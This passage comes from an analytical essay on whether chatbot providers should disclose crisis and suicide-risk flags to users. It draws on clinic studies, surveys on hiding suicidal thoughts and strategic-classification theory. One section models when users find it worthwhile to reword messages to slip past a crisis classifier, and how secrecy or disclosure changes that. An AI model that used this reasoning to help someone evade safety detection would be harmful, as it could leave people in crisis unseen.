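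VA's phrase about complex care needs hardly labels anyone as suicidal. A more direct notice might, depending partly on what the person has been told before. More than 90% of the patients whom REACH VET flagged in October 2020 already had a diagnosis of major depression or a substance use disorder, so a risk score added to a description they knew. A chatbot user may never have discussed suicide with a professional, and the notice could be their first such label.

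There is little evidence on whether people accept the label. The ward survey covered hopelessness, which is related to self-stigma, but people can feel hopeless without thinking less of themselves. Some Norwegian patients took offence at their own notes, which suggests that they rejected how they were described. None of the patient studies above measured self-stigma after a real notice.

There is better evidence that people fear what others who learn of the flag will do. Patients in Yarborough and colleagues' interviews mentioned forced treatment, and one who had tried to get life insurance worried that companies would use the information to deny people services. But these things could happen whether or not the patient knows about the flag, so silence wouldn't protect someone from an insurer that had the data.

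Telling the person adds to the exposure only when somebody else sees or hears the message. That possibility is the strongest part of the argument for the user with the shared device. A clinic could expose a patient in the same way. The VA model now includes violence by a partner, so a clinician who lists a woman's risk factors over the phone might be overheard by the partner who was violent. The sensible precaution is to check whether she is alone before mentioning the flag.

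The last premise, that harm follows, is largely untested. Reviews found no significant harm from asking people about suicide, but asking is different from telling them that software has flagged them. REACH VET's results don't settle the question either, because few patients may have known they were flagged. The stigma argument is therefore a good reason to be careful about wording and about who can see a notice, but using it to justify telling people nothing assumes a harm that none of these studies measured.

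### Whether secrecy implies something shameful

Silence may also create stigma. A doctor who calculates a patient's risk of a heart attack normally tells them the result. If the doctor hides a suicide risk score, a patient who finds out may conclude that suicide risk is too shameful to mention. Many of the people Yarborough and colleagues interviewed saw no reason to treat suicide predictions differently from predictions of cancer or heart disease. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to help reduce stigma by discussing mental health openly.

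One reply is that privacy doesn't imply shame, since people keep their bank details private without being ashamed of having a bank account. Privacy is a good reason to keep a crisis flag from a user's employer or partner, but it hardly explains keeping it from the user.

A better reply is that a heart attack score is more useful to the person who gets it, because the patient can take a statin and the score will mean much the same next week. Some interviewees similarly said that mental illness was harder to predict. A chatbot's crisis flag is often wrong and may be out of date within a day, so a provider could have a defensible reason not to tell the user about it.

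Secrecy can also send this message only to people who discover it, since someone who never learns of the flag can't feel ashamed that it was hidden. But chatbot users do discover hidden systems, as OpenAI found in September 2025, and then the silence may be harder to explain than the flag. The argument is plausible and seems easy to test, for example by asking people how they would feel about discovering an undisclosed suicide flag compared with an undisclosed heart attack score.

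### How a clinic differs from a chatbot

Even good results from clinics would transfer poorly to chatbots. In Yarborough and colleagues' study, case managers phoned patients at HealthPartners, where at least 14 of the 20 patients already knew the caller. A clinician who knows a veteran can pick a good moment to talk, notice if he goes quiet, and adjust. A chatbot notice comes from a company he has never spoken to, which sets the wording before anyone knows how he will react.

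VA also requires the clinician to contact the patient within two weeks of the flag. A patient who is told "you are at raised risk" is already talking to someone who can change his medication or book an appointment. One veteran in the ward survey thought such a call would be frightening, and suggested keeping appointments free the next day or the same week for everyone who was called. A general-purpose chatbot can notify a user within seconds, but can usually offer only a helpline number afterwards.

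Most patients at the mental health clinic in the same study filled in depression questionnaires at every visit and expected to be asked about suicide. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask about insomnia doesn't expect that, so a notice might surprise them more. They also haven't agreed to anything resembling treatment.

The patients who preferred email to a phone call liked being able to read the message alone and decide when to reply. A chatbot can offer that at any hour, but it would suit these patients only if its message included a way to reach a person who could answer questions about it.

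## Whether telling users more helps them avoid detection

VA clinicians may have kept quiet about flags to avoid upsetting their patients. Chatbot providers have another reason to keep quiet, because they fear users will learn to evade the classifier. That fear is reasonable, but what users do with the information depends largely on what they expect to happen after a flag.

### Rewording, provoking and concealing

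People often use the word "gaming" for three different behaviours, and telling users more affects each of them differently.

Rewording means changing a message so that the classifier doesn't flag it. One user may do it to hide a plan, and another to finish a novel. Adding context, such as saying that a request is for fiction, can change how a system interprets the request, whether or not the context is true. Users who want to reword benefit most from learning what triggers the classifier.

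Provoking a flag means writing something alarming to get the response it triggers. The teenager who set off Woebot's safety procedure over a gift card may have done something like this, and so would a controlling partner who typed desperate messages on someone else's phone. Provoking a flag becomes more tempting when a provider advertises a response that people want. A lonely user might fake a crisis to get a call from a nurse, but hardly anyone would do it to see a helpline number they could look up.

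Users conceal suicidal thoughts out of fear. A user who thinks the company might phone the police never mentions suicide, rather than experimenting with her wording, so the provider can't distinguish her from someone who is fine. She may be wrong about the police, and if so, telling her more could make her more open.

### When rewording is worth the effort

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) sets out the basic theory of rewording as a game. One player publishes a classifier, and the other can change its input, which takes money or effort. In the paper's opening example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used that number for admissions, parents could raise it by filling the attic with unread books.

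The second player gains 1 from a good result and loses 1 from a bad one, so turning a bad result into a good one is worth 2. A rational player does it only if they lose less than 2 in making the change.

For a crisis classifier, the good result is avoiding a flag. Suppose the system flags any message that scores 0.6 or more, and that lowering the score costs the user 10 per unit, in effort and in not being able to say what they meant. A user whose message scores *s* will reword it if

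$$10\,(s-0.6)<2, \quad\text{which means}\quad s<0.8$$

Users who score between 0.6 and 0.8 can therefore avoid being flagged, but the effort isn't worthwhile for anyone who scores higher. The novelist's suicide scene might score 0.9, and she would have to cut most of the material about suicide to avoid the flag. A user who hints at his plans might score 0.3, so the classifier misses him even if he doesn't know it exists.

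The provider could lower the threshold to 0.4 in response. Users who score 0.6 or more would then need at least 2 units of effort to get below it, so they would stop rewording. But the lower threshold would also flag people who score between 0.4 and 0.6. They are not in crisis under the table's unrealistic assumption that everyone who scores at least 0.6 is in crisis and nobody else is.

| Threshold | Users know it and reword when it is worth it | Users don't know it |
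|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Misses people in crisis who score 0.6 to 0.8 | No mistakes |
| 0.4 | No mistakes, but people who score 0.4 to 0.6 have to reword | Wrongly flags people who score 0.4 to 0.6 |

With the lower threshold, the people wrongly flagged are those who didn't try to avoid detection. They might include the user with the shared device, who isn't in crisis now.

Lowering the threshold could add many false positives, because crises are rare. The earlier example had 1,000 conversations from people in crisis and 999,000 from others. Suppose 300 of the people in crisis score between 0.6 and 0.8 and reword their messages, and 2% of the others score between 0.4 and 0.6. If the others don't know about the threshold, lowering it catches the 300 but adds about 20,000 false positives.

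A provider can also make the flag matter less. If a flag only brings up a panel that the user can dismiss, avoiding it might be worth 0.5 instead of 2. At the original threshold, only users who score between 0.6 and 0.65 would then bother to reword. In general,

$$\text{width of the escape range}=\frac{\text{benefit of avoiding the flag}}{\text{cost per unit of score}}$$

so cutting the benefit from 2 to 0.5 shrinks the range from 0.2 to 0.05. Telling users more can make rewording cheaper, because someone who knows which sentence caused the flag doesn't waste effort on the others. Even if that halved the cost, the range with the milder consequence would be only 0.1, half of what it was with the harsher consequence and less disclosure. How unwelcome the consequence is can therefore matter as much as how much the provider reveals.

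The benefit of avoiding a flag also varies between users. For a woman who shares her device with a controlling partner, it might be worth 6 if the flag could reach him, and she would reword a message whatever its score.

Users can find a consequence harsh even when the provider considers it mild. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), people who had used chatbots for mental-health support described safety refusals as a sudden withdrawal of that support. One recalled, "The first time the guardrails hit you, this feels awful." Many took a refusal as a sign that they had done something wrong, and they preferred wording that attributed it to the system's limits. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025), a conceptual paper, argues that scripted referrals can also feel like rejection but doesn't test this. A stiff reply may therefore give users more reason to reword their messages to avoid detection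 than a provider expects.

Someone in crisis probably doesn't weigh effort against benefit so precisely, and nobody has measured how much effort rewording a message takes a distressed person. The model is useful mainly because it separates the effort of avoiding a flag from the reason for doing so. The benefit of avoiding a flag also depends on what users believe will happen. If a user thinks the police will come when the real consequence is a panel, she will behave as if the benefit were 2, and an honest explanation could lower it to 0.5. But if the service really does alert somebody she is afraid of, an honest explanation will give her more reason to hide.

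### When secrecy makes a classifier less accurate

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an organisation sets its classifier on the assumption that people will game it, but keeps the details secret (the bottom right cell of the table above). The organisation makes the test stricter to allow for gaming, and people who would have passed by adjusting don't know how to adjust.

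They call the resulting loss the price of opacity, which is the classifier's error rate when people have to guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it. They proved that secrecy must lower accuracy if the share of people whose result it changes is more than twice the error rate under a public rule.

For example, suppose the classifier is wrong about 3% of people when they know the rule, and keeping the rule secret changes the result for 7%. At most 3 of those 7 percentage points can be corrections, because only 3% of the results were already wrong. At least 4 points must be new mistakes, so the error rate rises to at least 4%. If secrecy changed fewer results, it could raise or lower accuracy, and Ghalme and colleagues constructed a case in which it raised accuracy.

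They also ran simulations with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants tried to improve their applications after seeing how the classifier had treated a sample of others. When they had seen only a few cases, secrecy lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When they had seen 4,096 cases, it still lowered accuracy by about 4 points.

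When applicants had very few cases to learn from, about half of the qualified ones missed out on approval they would have got under a public rule. One applicant changed her application because she had drawn the wrong lesson from her contacts' rejections, and she would have been approved if she had left it alone. A chatbot user could similarly decide after one cold reply that mentioning sadness had caused it, and stop mentioning sadness, when the classifier had reacted to something else.

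These results give weaker support for publishing a crisis classifier's threshold than they first appear to. Loan applicants all want approval, but most chatbot users aren't trying to avoid detection, so a provider may have no reason to make its classifier stricter to allow for gaming. With an ordinary threshold, secrecy can help, as the top row of the table shows. The theory also treats a missed crisis and a false positive as equally bad, which few people would accept when the risk is suicide.

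The better argument against relying on secrecy is that it doesn't last. Hardt and colleagues point out that details leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. For instance, volunteers in Germany pooled their data to reverse-engineer the secret credit score produced by SCHUFA, the agency in the EU court case about automated decisions.

### What each design reveals

The designs differ in how soon users learn something and in whether they learn about the trigger or the consequence.

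| What the user gets | When | About the trigger | About the consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A silent change in the reply | At once | A hint, if the user notices | Only what shows in the reply |
| The model's name, when asked | At once | Possibly which message caused a switch | That another model is answering |
| A crisis banner | At once, with gaps between banners | Roughly which message | An offer of help |
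| A concern expressed in the chat | At once | Sometimes the exact detail | Usually nothing |
| A warning before an alert | Before staff review | Which conversation | Who may hear about it |
| An entry in the account settings (hypothetical) | After a delay, such as a day | A date and a broad category | Effects and expiry date |
| Public rules | Before the user writes anything | General topics | Who may hear about a flag, and when |

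Immediate feedback on a single message is the most useful kind to someone trying to reword it to avoid detection, because it shows how that wording was classified. A delayed entry for the whole account makes it harder to tell which message led to the classification, and the novelist can wait until the next day to read it.

Public rules can explain the consequences most fully while revealing the least about any one message. A page saying that only a human reviewer can approve an alert doesn't help a user word messages to avoid detection, but it may calm someone who imagined a machine calling the police. The rules do, however, tell users in general terms what to avoid. If a company announced that it contacts people only when a user describes a plan, someone with a plan would know to leave it out, though he might have guessed that anyway.

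Silent flagging also belongs in the table because users can notice when the replies change. The users who exposed ChatGPT's routing in September 2025 started from changes that OpenAI hadn't announced in the chat. A chatbot's tone varies for many reasons, so a single change is weak evidence of a flag. But silence protects the classifier least against the most determined users, who can look for a pattern over many replies.

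### Why patients hide suicidal thoughts

People often hide suicidal thoughts even when no classifier is involved. Roughly half of people who have such thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to an analysis described in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports on two online surveys, with 2,011 and 2,499 participants. Of those who had been suicidal, 38% in one survey and 37% in the other had kept it from their clinician.

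*It is never okay to talk about suicide* (Blanchard and Farber, 2020) provides the most detailed evidence on fear. It draws on short written answers from 66 psychotherapy clients about why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all being hospitalised against their will. Clients expected this even for mild suicidal thoughts. Shame and embarrassment mattered too, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled.

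Embarrassment was the most common reason in the two larger surveys, chosen by over 70% of people who had withheld something. More than half didn't want the clinician to judge or lecture them. Those surveys combined people who had hidden suicidal thoughts with people who had hidden depression, abuse or sexual assault, and hospitalisation is a less obvious worry for someone hiding abuse. Fear of hospital is probably more specific to suicide than embarrassment is. Participants also picked from a list, while Blanchard and Farber's clients wrote their own answers.

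Young people seem to worry about who else will find out. *Non-disclosing youth* found that the most common reason for not telling a mental health professional about suicidal thoughts, chosen by 133 people (25.9%), was doubt that the professional would keep it confidential. An interview study described by Psychiatric News (2018) found similar concerns about confidentiality, stigma and loss of autonomy. Many of the patients interviewed wanted doctors to listen without overreacting, and talk of hospital could damage their trust in the health system.

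People also learn from each other what to expect. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems* analysed TikTok videos and found that 31, about a third, presented disclosure as something that gets punished. Nine described going to hospital after being honest. People who post such videos are not a representative sample, but their stories may influence viewers more than a help page does. A few videos about a chatbot company mistakenly phoning someone's mother could similarly undo much of the effect of careful wording.

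Blanchard and Farber concluded that therapists should explain clearly what does and doesn't lead to hospitalisation, because clients weigh the risks of disclosure and may overestimate them. But patients could also use that explanation to avoid being hospitalised. If a patient learns that passing suicidal thoughts won't put her in hospital but a plan might, she could talk about the thoughts and hide the plan.

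Her therapist would still know more than if she hid both. The therapist could also ask more questions, which a company that has published its rules may not be able to do. But the clients only predicted they would be more honest, and the study didn't test whether an explanation changed what anyone disclosed.

### Whether people confide in a monitored chatbot

Part of a chatbot's appeal is that it isn't a person. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents who self-injure, one participant said that a chatbot was "almost easier to open up to, because you know it's not human." Telling users that a staff member may read the conversation could make it less easy to open up.

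Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website about suicide, predicted that far fewer suicidal people would confide in ChatGPT if it started notifying the police, helpline staff or other people. Some experience from crisis lines supports this prediction. In *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, a volunteer guessed that about 75% of texters in high-risk conversations stop replying when asked for details such as their surname and address, but he warned that this shouldn't count as data. The texters were also facing a likely emergency call at that moment, which is more alarming than a general notice about monitoring.

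In the most relevant survey, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 21.3% had turned to a chatbot partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could look after him if the participant went into hospital.

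Only 5.9% gave fear of professionals or the care system as their most important reason, though, while 49% gave a social reason, such as not wanting to burden someone or fearing judgement. Alerting a friend might therefore put off some people who would not mind a nurse being alerted. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026) studied 30 young adults with recent suicidal thoughts and found that some held back from telling people close to them because those people might start watching them for warning signs.

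Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to a message in which someone says they are thinking about killing themselves. They then scored, on a scale from −3 to +3, how strongly each person preferred being given resources or passed to a human over continuing the conversation.

| Participants | Average preference for resources or a human |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
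| Any suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

The people at highest risk were close to neutral about outside help on average, but they wanted it much less than the people who were least likely to need it. The whole sample was divided on immediately connecting the user to a human, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. If this difference between risk groups holds during a real crisis, the users most likely to trigger an alert will also have a stronger reason than others to avoid one.

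However, participants rated openness about the limits of privacy as more important than emotional warmth, with averages of 4.34 and 3.99 on a five-point scale. The survey didn't cover whether they would still have confided in the chatbot after learning that it was monitored.

People may also keep using a chatbot despite worrying about monitoring. *From needs assessment to usability testing* reports interviews about a planned chatbot for victims of domestic violence. The interviewees worried about who might read or monitor the messages, but very few said this would stop them from using it. They insisted on anonymity and on leaving no digital traces, so their answers may not apply to a ChatGPT account with a name and a stored history.

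None of these studies compared people who knew about monitoring with similar people who didn't. A provider could make this comparison by showing a random half of new users a clear explanation of monitoring and its consequences. Counting flags afterwards wouldn't be enough, since fewer flags could mean either less distress or more hiding. *When the clinician becomes the manager* describes how patients can finish a safety plan and seem cooperative while hiding their intentions. A user could likewise hide suicidal thoughts while chatting every day about other things. The researchers would have to ask both groups whether they had felt suicidal and whether they had told the chatbot, using an anonymous survey that the provider couldn't link to their accounts.
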